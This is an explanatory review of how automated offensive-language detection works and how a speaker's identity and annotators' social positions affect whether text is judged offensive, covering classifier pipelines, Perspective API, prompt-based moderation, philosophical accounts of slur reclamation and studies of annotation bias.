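# Speaker Identity and Target-Group Judgement in Offensive-Language Detection

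## How does a machine come to judge a text offensive?

Offensive-language detection is the use of software to find insulting, abusive or hateful text. News sites apply it to reader comments, social media companies to posts, and AI developers to the text their models learn from and produce. Almost all large platforms now use machine-learning classifiers (programs that learn from examples to sort texts into categories) as their first line of moderation, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). Human moderators mostly handle edge cases and appeals.

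A typical classifier receives only a string of text, while the people in a conversation usually know much more. A speaker addresses a recipient, onlookers may read along, and the remark may be about or aimed at a target group that any of them might belong to. Each of them has a social position, meaning their place in the group memberships and power relations that affect the exchange. Developers add another person, the annotator, who labels texts to train or test a classifier.

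Who is speaking and whose judgement sets the label are separate questions. The speaker matters because a sentence can mean one thing from a member of the target group (an in-group speaker) and another from an outsider (an out-group speaker). The source of the label matters because annotators may also be in-group or out-group.

### Offensive, toxic, hateful

Offensive language is the broadest label in use and covers anything that some reader would find insulting or demeaning. "He plays the violin like an accountant" will offend a few accountants, but it is unlikely to make anyone leave a conversation. Toxicity is the label for rude or disrespectful comments that are likely to make people leave, such as "You're an idiot, stop posting." Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, which that comment does not do. "People of that faith are liars by nature" is hate speech,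 even though it contains no swear word.

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) analysed 20 definitions of hate speech and found 14 recurring elements. They class malevolent content towards a person or group as offensive language. They count it as hate speech only when the attack is based on characteristics attributed to a group, so much offensive language is not hate speech.

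Definitions of hate speech differ. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hate Speech*, Anderson and Barnes (2022) treat it as an open question whether dominant groups can be targets. They also set out the legal scholar Robert Post's four ways of defining the term, which are by the harm it causes, the words it uses, the ideas it conveys or its relation to dignity. Post advises picking whichever serves the purpose at hand. Computer scientists mostly do this without saying so. Their definitions usually take the form of annotation guidelines, as *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out, and are meant to produce labels consistent enough to train a model on.

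### From a pile of posts to a decision

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) went through nearly every step of the standard pipeline in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They began with a list of terms that internet users had reported as hate speech to the website Hatebase. They searched Twitter for those terms, downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found, and drew about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. This first step shapes the result because it excluded hateful tweets without a listed term and included thousands of everyday tweets that happened to contain one.

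Davidson and colleagues then defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that its author intends to be derogatory, humiliating or insulting to the group's members. This definition depends partly on the author's intention, whereas toxicity depends on the effect on readers, and a tweet on its own is weak evidence of either.

Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower then sorted the tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, or neither. At least three people read each tweet, and the majority choice became its label. Combining several people's labels into one, by vote or by average, is called aggregation. The final labels were hate speech for 5% of the tweets and offensive language for 76%.

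To train the classifier, the researchers converted each tweet into features such as single words, short word sequences and parts of speech. They then fitted a statistical model that weights each feature and combines the weights into a probability for each category. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. It does not use the written definition. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier of this kind never has access to the policy and can only infer it from the labelled examples.

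A probability still has to be turned into a decision. Davidson and colleagues took the most probable category, but a website that receives a single score has to choose a threshold and an action. The Coral Project's plugin for its open-source commenting software warns users and, by default, rejects comments that score above 0.8. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes other sites that sort the moderators' queue by score, or publish whatever falls below the threshold without human review.

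Wherever the threshold is set, the system will make two kinds of error. It will flag some acceptable texts (false positives) and let through some unacceptable ones (false negatives). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained did well overall, with precision and recall of about 0.9, but it missed 39% of the tweets labelled as hate speech, and only 44% of the tweets it classified as hate speech had that label. The 44% figure is low largely because hateful tweets were rare in the data. The model mistook only about 5% of the merely offensive tweets for hate speech, but there were about fifteen of those for every hateful one, so false alarms outnumbered correct detections.

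All these figures are calculated by treating the majority label as correct. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet, apparently calling for a boycott of a sports team over its racist name, that their annotators had marked as hate speech, probably because the name is a slur. The classifier labelled it offensive but not hate speech, which was scored as a miss. Correcting wrong labels, or using annotators who answered differently, would change the error rates even if the classifier stayed the same.

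### Five annotators and one slur

Suppose a post reads "Look at these [slur]s, late to their own party again." The account has no name, photo or history. Three of five annotators label the post offensive. Under majority voting, the final label is "offensive", the same as if all five had agreed.

Majority voting discards the margin. If 60% of all possible annotators would call the post offensive, most members of a random panel of five will still call it inoffensive about 32% of the time. An average would at least preserve the split, as a score of 0.6.

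Neither method records who the dissenters were or how they interpreted the text. Suppose the two dissenters are the only members of the target group on a panel of five, and they took the author for a friend teasing friends. That reading is natural when a group has reclaimed a slur and its members use it among themselves to express pride or solidarity. The other three pictured a stranger sneering. All five may agree about the words and disagree only about who wrote them, but the classifier is still trained on one more example of the slur labelled "offensive". If the votes were reversed, the two group members could have recognised an insult that the three outsiders missed, and the tally would be the same.

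Small groups seldom win majority votes. If the target group makes up a tenth of the annotator pool, 59% of random five-person panels will include none of its members, and fewer than 1% will have an in-group majority. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that majority voting can obscure minority perspectives in this way. Their survey is part of perspectivism, a movement whose adherents hold that researchers should keep and model systematic disagreement rather than remove it as error. Some disagreement is error, though, so a lone dissent may not reflect a different perspective. Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time.

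Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far annotators agree across a whole dataset. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when annotators disagree more than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is rare. Two annotators who each marked one post in twenty as hateful at random would still agree on about 90% of posts, because both would nearly always say no. At the same labelling rates, 92% agreement would give an alpha of only about 0.16. Cohen's kappa also corrects for chance, but for a pair of raters, and Chance and Chang (2026) use it in *Policy Over Purpose* to compare a model's labels with a human majority.

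CrowdFlower reported 92% agreement on the tweets in the 2017 study, but the annotators were unanimous on only about a quarter of the tweets that a majority called hate speech, compared with some 70% of those that a majority called offensive. The disagreement was concentrated in the category that the researchers most wanted to detect. Alpha would have measured overall agreement better, but it would not have explained the split, because careless work, an ambiguous text and a real difference between two groups of annotators can all produce the same low value.

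Part of the difficulty comes from what scholars of social media call context collapse, in which a post reaches people outside its intended audience, who lack the shared knowledge its author relied on. Annotation is an extreme case, because the annotator of the party post is a stranger to everyone involved and sees one line of what may have been a long exchange.

### Perspective API

For most of the past decade the best-known product of this pipeline was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sent it a comment and got back scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that since its launch in 2017 the service has reached over 1,000 partners, 18 languages and almost two billion uses a day. Researchers also used it, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE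 API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. Some researchers had used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and others to grade the models' output.

Rieder and Skop report that the main toxicity score was trained on comments that at least ten crowd workers each had rated on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The workers saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The workers' instructions joined these two conditions with "or", so a rude comment that wouldn't make anyone leave could still count as toxic in the training data.

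Jigsaw described the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, not as a measure of severity. A mild insult that everybody recognises should therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. However, Jigsaw had normalised the score against an artificial dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.8 did not mean that eight readers in ten would object. For this reason, Hartmann and colleagues doubt that the score could be interpreted even as a likelihood.

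Their more basic complaint is that the term "a reader" does not specify who is reading. The same toxic comment can repel some people and engage others, depending on their relationship to it, and the service gave a text the same score regardless of who wrote it or whom it targeted. Jigsaw also did not document its annotators' demographics. Outsiders could show, for instance, that the system over-flagged African-American English, but they could not tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

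The service is in its last weeks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the final day. Jigsaw stopped handling usage and quota requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. It says it is closing the service because progress in AI has reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

### Policy written as a prompt

Many of the likely successors to trained classifiers are large language models that apply a policy written in plain language. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes the change. In the older pipeline, annotators label posts according to a policy, and their labels are used to train a classifier. In the newer one, the operator puts the policy in the prompt with the post and asks the model whether the post breaks it. The operator can then change a rule by editing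 a sentence, without new labelling or training. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model built for this purpose, which returns its reasoning along with its decision.

Trained classifiers are still in use. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the new model, which is also slow and expensive to run. In its own systems, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look. Thresholds are also still used. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy and produces a probability that a text violates it, and Chance and Chang, who examine ShieldGemma among other systems, set the threshold at 0.5.

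The wording and format of a prompt can also affect a model's judgement. Palla and colleagues warn that switching from paragraphs to bullet points can change a model's answers. When Melis and colleagues gave three language models different definitions of hate speech, a more detailed definition sometimes reduced false negatives and sometimes false positives, with no pattern that held for all three. Those models were small and are now well behind the best, so the size of the effect may be different in stronger models.

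A platform can include facts about the speaker in the prompt if it knows them. As for whose judgement counts, Hartmann and colleagues observe that the choice of definition passes to whoever writes the prompt. Annotators still have a role. OpenAI trained the in-house forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. Palla and colleagues note that operators often compare a model's decisions with human labels to check whether it applies a policy as intended.

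## Why can the same words offend from one speaker and not from another?

Knowing who wrote a post helps a moderator only if the moderator also knows how the writer's identity affects the way the post should be read. Philosophers of language have studied this effect mostly through slurs, words that can demean people for belonging to a group. Their hardest case is reclamation, which many of them call appropriation. In *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, Ritchie (2017) sets out two facts about reclaimed slurs that a theory has to explain. Members of the target group can use such a word warmly or as an insult. Outsiders can use it only as an insult, apart from the occasional friend whom the group treats as one of its own. If a gay man posts a homophobic slur about his friends, his being gay means he could be using it affectionately, but he could still mean it as an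 insult.

### Insult as part of the word's meaning

Most philosophers who write about slurs place the insult in the word's conventional meaning, but they disagree about how it gets there. Ritchie sorts their views into four types. Christopher Hom holds that the insult is part of what a sentence asserts. On his view, calling someone by a slur for Chinese people means claiming that he ought to suffer certain kinds of bad treatment because of certain supposed traits, all because he is Chinese. Other philosophers think a sentence with a slur presupposes contempt, whether it affirms or denies something, just as "Andy quit smoking" and "Andy did not quit smoking" both presuppose that Andy used to smoke. Others compare slurs with "but". "Poor but honest" suggests that poor people are seldom honest, although it asserts only what "poor and honest" does. Robin Jeshion holds that a slur picks out a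 group and also directly expresses contempt for its members.

Speakers of a language share its word meanings, so all these views imply that a slur insults regardless of who uses it. That fits a stranger shouting abuse, but not friends teasing each other. The usual explanation is that reclamation gives the slur a second, friendly meaning. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore objected in 2013 that people can normally choose whichever meaning of an ambiguous word they like, as when anyone uses "bank" for the side of a river. If a slur were ambiguous in this way, a well-meaning outsider could use it in the friendly sense too.

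### Insult as the breaking of a ban

Anderson and Lepore argued that slurs offend because the speaker has broken a prohibition on the word, not because the word has a derogatory meaning. An outsider therefore offends even with kind intentions, while members of the target group do not offend if the prohibition exempts them. The prohibition also explains why merely quoting a slur can upset people. But an exemption only removes a reason to object, so it does not explain how a reclaimed slur comes to convey pride, or how one member of a group can still use it to wound another. Popa-Wyatt's *Reclamation* describes how some less conspicuous gay men once used slurs for flamboyant gay men, and may sometimes have meant them as insults.

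Lepore has since changed his mind. In *Inflammatory Language*, he rejects both meaning and taboo as the source of the offence. The Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (2022), which introduces one of his lectures, instead attributes the bad associations to particular spoken or written forms of a word, not to the word itself. This would help explain why people sometimes take offence at a harmless word that only sounds like a slur. Jeshion (2025) discusses this reaction in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, a reply to Lepore and his co-author Una Stojnić.

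The new theory fits the N-word fairly well, because the form that Black speakers reclaimed ends in "-a" and the racist form ends in "-er". It fits "queer" badly, because the word sounds the same whether it is used as a slogan or an insult. A filter that matches spellings has the same limitation. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony argues that a sound offends because hearers recognise a particular word in it. She adds that reclaimed words still offend when someone uses them as slurs, which is easier to explain if the offence depends on the word and the conventions around it.

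### Reclaimed use as irony

Claudia Bianchi proposed in 2014 that people who reclaim a slur are being ironic. Jusińska (2021) explains in *Slur Reclamation* that, on the theory of communication behind this proposal, speakers sometimes repeat or imitate what others say or think to show their attitude to it, and in irony that attitude is one of distance. In Bianchi's example, two gay friends, Al and Bob, are talking about a new colleague, Tom, and Al says he is sure Tom is a [slur]. Al sincerely means that Tom is gay, but he mocks the idea that gay men deserve contempt, so the irony covers only part of his sentence.

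Bianchi's theory explains the difference between speakers by the evidence listeners have about each speaker's attitude. Bob can be confident that Al does not share the homophobe's contempt, because Al is gay. A straight friend might reject that contempt just as firmly, but would have to make the rejection unmistakable, and anyone who overheard could still misunderstand. The theory therefore allows for the rare outsider who uses a reclaimed slur without offending. It also implies that an in-group speaker can offend. If Al posts the same sentence online, readers who do not know him lack the evidence that reassured Bob.

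Irony explains less once a reclaimed word's new use is established. A university that names a department "Queer Studies", for example, is not imitating a bigot. Jeshion objects that an ironic use keeps the hostile meaning and depends on it, so irony alone cannot explain how a slur stops being hostile. Bianchi accepts that "gay" and "queer" now have new meanings and suggests that widespread ironic use can lead to such a change, but she does not explain how. In her later *Call me by my name*, Bianchi (2024) puts more weight on reclamation's positive effects, arguing that it helps targets form positive identities and mark the boundaries of their communities, which is more than mocking a bigot would achieve by itself.

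### A new meaning, for everyone or for members only

Jeshion's 2020 account starts from how a slur's meaning changes and distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, people openly call themselves by the slur, express pride in what it names, and present it to everyone as an appropriate name for the group. "Queer" is her main example. In insular reclamation, people use the slur among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression and do not offer it to outsiders, as with the N-word. In both kinds, a few speakers begin using the word in a new way, others copy them, and eventually the new use becomes a convention that exists beside the old one or replaces it.

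On Jeshion's account, outsiders may in time say "queer" politely, but they may not use the N-word, because its friendly meaning depends on a shared experience of discrimination. This difference lets Jeshion answer the objection about "bank" better than someone who merely adds a second dictionary entry.

Jusińska argues that Jeshion neglects how the new meaning gets started, and so misdescribes the history of "queer". Jeshion regards pride reclamation as sincere and direct, with no need for mockery. But in a flyer handed out at New York's 1990 Pride march, which Popa-Wyatt quotes, activists called the word a "sly and ironic weapon we can steal from the homophobe's hands". Jusińska therefore proposes a sequence in which members of the group first turn the slur ironically against those who use it, then adopt that defiance as part of who they are, and a new meaning forms as other members imitate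 them. Outsiders may adopt the new meaning, recognise it without using it, or alter it. They altered "queer" from a confrontational word into a general label for people who are not heterosexual or cisgender.

Her account fits the history better than either of the theories she combines. It is less helpful with a single post written halfway through the process, when several meanings are in use and different communities within the group favour different ones.

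### "We" in the meaning of the word

Ritchie tries to defend the idea of a second meaning by making the speaker's group membership part of it. Her example is "I'm going out with my bitches tonight." On both readings, the speaker is going out with women. The hostile meaning adds that they are contemptible for being women, and the reclaimed meaning adds something like "we women are laudable for being women". Only a woman can truthfully include herself in "we women", so when a man intends the reclaimed meaning, his hearers are likely to understand the insult instead.

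Ordinary uses of "we" also depend on who is speaking. "We get paid less than men for doing the same work" can be about women in general only if a woman says it. Ritchie chooses "we" over "I" because a woman can use the word with pride in women while having a low opinion of herself.

Such a strict rule about outsiders makes every exception a problem. Ritchie suggests that a trusted friend might count as a member for the length of a conversation, or that the friend's words might literally slur the group while everyone present understands that no insult was intended. *Who Reclaims Slurs?* presents evidence that outsiders sometimes reclaim slurs, and treats the restriction to group members as only an approximation. In a footnote, Ritchie describes how rival supporters taunted fans of the Brazilian football club Flamengo with "favelado", a slur for people who live in slums, and the fans adopted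 it as a term of solidarity. Ritchie counts this as close to in-group use because the rivals had aimed the word at them. But that makes the criterion having been called the slur, rather than belonging to the group.

Because group membership doesn't show which meaning a member intends, Ritchie relies on tone, topic and the relationship between the people talking, the same cues hearers use to work out which kind of bank someone has in mind.

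### Power, and the people who object

Popa-Wyatt attributes the difference between speakers to power. She regards a slur as a move in a conversation that assigns its target a low position and the speaker a high one. The move works only if the difference in power is believable. A gay man who calls himself queer is not believable as an oppressor, so the move fails. If enough members of his group use the word this way together, they can establish a rival move that assigns them a high position.

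She sets this out as a simple game between an oppressor and a target, each of whom may use the word or keep quiet:

| | Target labels self proudly | Target does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Oppressor uses slur** | (−1, +1) or (0, 0) | (+1, −1) |
| **Oppressor does not** | (−1, +1) | (0, 0) |

The first number in each pair is the oppressor's gain or loss of power and the second is the target's. Whatever the oppressor does, the target does better by self-labelling. If the result is a draw when both use the slur, the oppressor also does better by using it, so reclamation may not end abuse.

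Popa-Wyatt chose these numbers to explain what researchers had observed, so they do not confirm the theory. It gets some support from experiments by the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues, in which people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a slur, and observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. However, the game omits a harm that some members of target groups consider decisive. Popa-Wyatt cites the legal scholar Randall Kennedy, who reports that some African Americans condemn even affectionate uses of the N-word because they make it seem acceptable to white onlookers. So an in-group speaker can offend an in-group listener who understands that the speaker meant no insult.

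The choice of theory determines what a labeller needs to know about a post. If Ritchie is right, the labeller needs to know whether the author belongs to the target group. If Bianchi is right, they need evidence that readers could see the author's real attitude, and if Jeshion is right, they need the history of the particular word. None of these theories settles whose reaction should count when the speaker's meaning is clear and listeners still disagree.

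### Offence as a relation

In the computer science paper *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) argue that offensiveness depends on the relations among the people involved and is not a fixed property of the words. These people are the producer (the speaker), the receiver (the recipient), the perceivers (the onlookers) and the target (the person or group that the message names or implies). The same tweet can therefore be harmless between producer and receiver but offensive to a perceiver.

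One of their examples is a tweet by the drag queen Darienne Lake: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." Lake is the producer, and the person she is congratulating is both receiver and target. Everyone else on Twitter is a potential perceiver. People who know how drag queens talk will read the tweet as praise, while others may see only an insult. The example is originally from Oliva and colleagues, who found that Perspective API gave drag queens' tweets misleadingly high toxicity scores.

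Linguists call this kind of talk mock impoliteness. Jonathan Culpeper defines it as impolite expressions whose effects the context cancels, because the insult plainly does not fit the situation. Many groups of friends do it, but drag queens also use it to build a thick skin, according to Sean McKinnon's 2017 study of their backstage talk. By trading insults with friends, they learn to withstand the same insults from hostile people. This practice requires using the words that harassers use, so a bystander can easily confuse it with harassment.

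Díaz and colleagues see a precedent for the drag queens in the Cynics, ancient Greek philosophers who scorned social convention and used insults to attack it. Diogenes rolled in hot sand and in winter embraced snow-covered statues to harden himself. The researchers argue that both the Cynics and the drag queens train for adversity and use offence to criticise norms from a position of weakness. The Cynics were pursuing virtue, however, while the drag queens want solidarity and survival.

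The parallel supports the claim that offensive speech can have a serious purpose, but it fits less well with the emphasis Díaz and colleagues place on consent. Cynics used insults to provoke people in public, and those people had not agreed to take part.

### Two homophobes and the absence of harm

Díaz and colleagues distinguish mock impoliteness from abuse first by mutual recognition, meaning that the speaker and recipient both know they share an identity and a custom of joking this way. Someone new to drag may not know the custom and may mistake a joke for malice. Consent is also necessary, because some people know the custom but don't want to take part in it.

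Even when speakers recognise each other's customs and consent to them, their offensive language may not be acceptable. Two homophobes who enjoy trading slurs about gay people fully meet both conditions, but unlike the drag queens, they demean people who are not taking part. Díaz and colleagues therefore ask what ends the language serves. Some ends concern the individuals who are talking or are named in the message. Others are collective and affect members of a group who merely see the exchange, for instance in a social media feed. The drag queens' banter strengthens the group that the slurs target, while the homophobes' banter degrades it. The researchers propose the "verifiable absence of harm" as a sufficient condition for allowing offensive language.

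They give no procedure for verifying it, and strictly speaking nobody could. The difficulty is clearest with the philosopher Susan Brison's definition of hate speech, which Anderson and Barnes discuss. It includes three forms: vilifying someone face to face, creating a hostile or intimidating environment, and libelling a group. A moderator could ask the receiver about vilification. But a hostile environment may build up over hundreds of posts, none of which would be enough by itself, and a group's reputation can suffer among readers who never respond.

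Platforms record some reactions, such as complaints, blocks and departures from a conversation. Díaz and colleagues point out that people who often face abuse may put up with more of it before they leave. A lack of recorded reactions is therefore least informative about the groups that moderators most need to protect. Even Lake's tweet might fail a strict test, because a passing reader could take offence, and misunderstood banter could make slurs seem normal.

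Private conversation makes the condition even harder to apply. If the two homophobes exchange their messages privately, no gay person reads them, so a platform looking for injured parties would find none. Díaz and colleagues argue, using antisemitic messages as their example, that private speech can do harm by inciting hatred or violence. This is plausible, but verification would then have to cover what a message might lead someone to do later. *No Harm, Still Foul* goes further and argues that slurring is wrong regardless of its effects. If so, a platform that proved a message harmless would have a reason to leave it up, but would not have shown that it was unobjectionable.

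Moderators could apply a more modest standard, allowing a post when they have good evidence of a shared custom and no sign of harm to the target group. They would still have to decide how much evidence is enough and what to do with the many posts for which they have none, since a post that fails this standard might still be acceptable.

### Style as a clue to shared norms

Two of the same researchers tried to bring the idea closer to something a computer could measure. Amironesei and Díaz (2023), in *Relationality and Offensive Speech*, list four conditions on which offensiveness depends:

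- the social and cultural background
- the dynamics between the people who give offence and those who are its object
- in-group and out-group norms about the language
- the outcomes, including actual and potential harm

A labeller judging the post about guests late to their own party would want to know how people in that place regard the slur and whether the author is a friend or a harasser. It would also help to know whether members of the targeted group use the word among themselves and how the guests reacted.

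In 2021, Dirk Hovy and Diyi Yang drew up a longer list for language processing in general. Their seven factors are the speaker, the receiver, their social relations, the context, social norms, culture and ideology, and the goals of the communication. Amironesei and Díaz argue that social relations are the best way to organise the rest. A text-only classifier has to infer all seven from the words alone. Both lists help identify what is missing from a dataset, but neither includes weights for its factors or a rule for resolving conflicts. Díaz and colleagues leave open whose reaction should take priority if the receiver of a tweet laughs and other members of the same group object.

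As a practical start, Amironesei and Díaz suggest looking at linguistic style, or how people write rather than what they write about. They cite a 2020 study by Osama Khalid and Padmini Srinivasan showing that style reliably predicts which group a person belongs to, whatever the content. Software could compare the writing of two people in an exchange. If their styles were similar, it could infer that they probably share norms, which would make a friendly reading of a slur more likely. Nobody would have to declare an identity, and the method could allow for people who write differently in different company. Amironesei and Díaz offer this as a research proposal and report no test of it.

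They acknowledge that relying on style could go wrong in several ways. People imitate a style to mock a group, win its trust or impersonate its members, and they may also write in the style their workplace requires. A deeper difficulty is that the two homophobes may also share a style, and they would correctly pass as friends with shared norms. Style can be evidence of mutual recognition, but it can't show whether the shared norms are hostile to the target.

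Other data that Amironesei and Díaz recommend, such as likes, follower networks and past conversations, could help to show that two people are on good terms. But the homophobes would also appear to be on good terms with each other. To tell them from the drag queens, a system would need some indication of whether the speakers belong to the group their words target, which is often impossible to verify online. Amironesei and Díaz note that guessing can also do harm, citing research on automatic gender recognition in which transgender and gender-nonconforming people described how such systems could misgender them.

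## How do labels change when the speaker's social position is taken into account?

An annotator who sees only the text of a post has no more information about its author than the detection software does. Researchers who want labels to reflect the speaker's social position therefore need a way to specify who the speaker is. Some have asked annotators to guess from the text, some have had a language model invent a speaker, and some have shown annotators an estimate of the real author's race. The method affects both how much the labels change and how much researchers can conclude from the change.

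### Social Bias Frames and the guessed speaker

Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2020), in *Social Bias Frames*, replaced the single offensiveness label with a form that has seven entries. They wanted the labels to explain what a post implies about a group, since people often convey a stereotype without stating it. One of their examples is a post whose author promises to keep a thread going until "non-lifting [slur]s stop lifting like idiots at the gym". The slur is one for gay men, and the completed form looks like this:

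| Entry | Possible answers | The gym post |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness (could it offend anyone?) | yes, maybe, no | yes |
| Intent to offend | yes, probably, probably not, no | yes |
| Lewd or sexual content | yes, maybe, no | no |
| Group implication | a group, or only an individual | a group |
| Targeted group | free text | gay men |
| Implied statement | free text | gay men are weak and not manly |
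| In-group language (might the author belong to the group?) | yes, maybe, no | no |

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, filled in the form for 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and known hate sites, with three workers on each post.

Sap and colleagues included the last entry because reclaimed slurs and self-deprecating jokes can come across differently from a member of the group. It records only whether the worker thought the author belonged to a group that the post mentioned, not the author's actual identity. Either a gay man teasing his friends or a homophobe could have written the gym post, and the "no" in the table means that the homophobe seemed more likely.

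Workers answered "yes" to this question only about 5% of the time. They agreed on 94% of posts, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 for offensiveness. "Yes" answers were rare partly because many posts came from forums for offensive jokes or from white-supremacist sites, where few writers would belong to the groups they wrote about. The choice of workers may also have contributed, since 82% were White and only 4% were Black. If all workers labelled the same number of posts, about one post in nine had a Black annotator who might have recognised a familiar way of talking.

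The order of the questions also left some in-group speakers unrecorded. Workers reached the speaker question only if they had marked a post as potentially offensive and named a group. A worker who marked a post harmless because it used a reclaimed slur in a friendly way could not record that its author seemed to be in-group. Because the speaker question came after the offensiveness question, the data also do not show how a worker would have labelled the same words from somebody else.

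Sap and colleagues then trained GPT and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI, to complete the form. Only one of the three versions they compared predicted any in-group language, and it found 14% of the cases. A modern model would probably do better, but if trained on these answers, it would learn to reproduce the guesses of mostly White workers. Researchers can avoid this guessing by telling annotators who the speaker is. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) asked annotators to judge the same tweet for an in-group and an out-group author.

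### One compliment from two speakers

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *COBRA Frames*, made the speaker part of the material that the label describes. Each of their frames starts with a statement and three short descriptions of its context, covering the situation, the speaker and the listener. Seven explanations follow, all in free text. Their main example is the remark "I'm impressed that your English is so good!":

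| | White speaker, Black listener, workplace meeting | Teacher, student, English class |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's intent | to give a compliment | to give a compliment |
| Target group | Black people | none |
| Power dynamics | racial power differential | none |
| Implication | non-white people are not native English speakers | the listener has done well |
| Emotional reaction | annoyance, anger | happiness |
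| Cognitive reaction | avoiding the speaker | more confidence in speaking |
| Offensiveness | microaggression | harmless |

A microaggression is a small and often unintended slight against someone as a member of a group. The speaker means well in both columns, so evidence of good intentions, which is central to Bianchi's account of reclaimed slurs, would not distinguish the two cases. The sentence also contains no insulting words. The colleague offends by showing surprise at something the listener had every reason to take for granted.

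The speaker, the listener and the situation all change between the example's columns. The example does not cover a White teacher and a Black student in an English class, so it cannot show how much of the difference is due to the speaker's identity.

To produce frames in bulk, Zhou and colleagues took statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of offensive remarks written by GPT-3, and had GPT-3.5 invent up to three plausible contexts for each and write the explanations. The corpus has 32,582 frames for 11,648 different statements. Three annotators checked samples of it, and at least two of the three found 92% of the contexts plausible and 97% of the explanations likely.

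Zhou and colleagues separately tested how far context alone can change a judgement. They collected 1,000 remarks from a website where people report microaggressions, and GPT-3.5 wrote both a harmless and an offensive context for 982 of them. For example, "It's not a big deal, just let it go" is kind when a host says it to a friend who has broken a cup, but sexist when a man says it to a female colleague in a conversation about sexual harassment. For 172 remarks, or about one in six, all three annotators agreed that one context made the remark offensive and the other made it harmless. The rate for ordinary posts may be higher or lower, because Zhou and colleagues picked remarks that people can easily take in two ways, which raises the figure, but also required unanimity, which lowers it.

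The annotators also chose which of the two contexts made each remark worse. Friends were talking in 60% of the milder contexts but only 5% of the worse ones. Of the worse contexts, 43% involved strangers and 28% were set in workplaces. Much of the change therefore seems to come from how well the people know each other, which a label for the speaker's race or gender would not record.

### Models with and without the context

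Zhou and colleagues trained their own models to write the explanations and had annotators judge a sample of 100 cases. All three annotators accepted 67% of the explanations from a model trained and used without the context, 71% from a model given the context only in training, and 75% from a model given it both in training and in use.

The difference was larger on the 172 reversible remarks, partly because a model without the context could only score 50% on them. It gives the same answer for both versions of a remark, so it is always right about one and wrong about the other. With the context, a model of the same size reached 66.5% accuracy and a larger one reached 71.4%. GPT-3.5, which had generated the training data, reached only 55%.

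Nearly all the remaining mistakes were false alarms. The best model detected 97% of the offensive versions, but with a precision of 64%, it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 flagged almost nine in ten of them. It inferred a slight against people of colour when a professor told a student "Wow! You're so articulate!!", although the context did not mention anyone's race. These models are several generations old, and current ones may be much better. But the false alarms matter, because the usual reason for adding context is to stop systems from flagging harmless speech.

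### African American English in the training data

The speakers in COBRA are fictional, but *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines tweets by real people, particularly tweets in African American English. Many Black Americans use this dialect, though not all of them and not in every situation. Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of at least 90% and "I saw him yesterday" a score below 10%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless and equivalent in meaning.

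The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built from 60 million geotagged tweets and census data on race. They compared these estimates with the labels in two widely used datasets. In the 2017 dataset from Davidson and colleagues, the correlation between African American English and the label "offensive" was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a set of about 100,000 tweets that Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues published in 2018, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35.

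Correlations like these do not prove that the annotators were wrong. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. Neither dataset is a random sample of tweets, and some of the search terms used to collect the 2017 dataset have friendly uses in African American English.

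Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the 2017 dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English. Both rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, so any bias in the labels is additional. The researchers also ran the classifier on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race. On average, it gave tweets by Black users a 20% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by White users.

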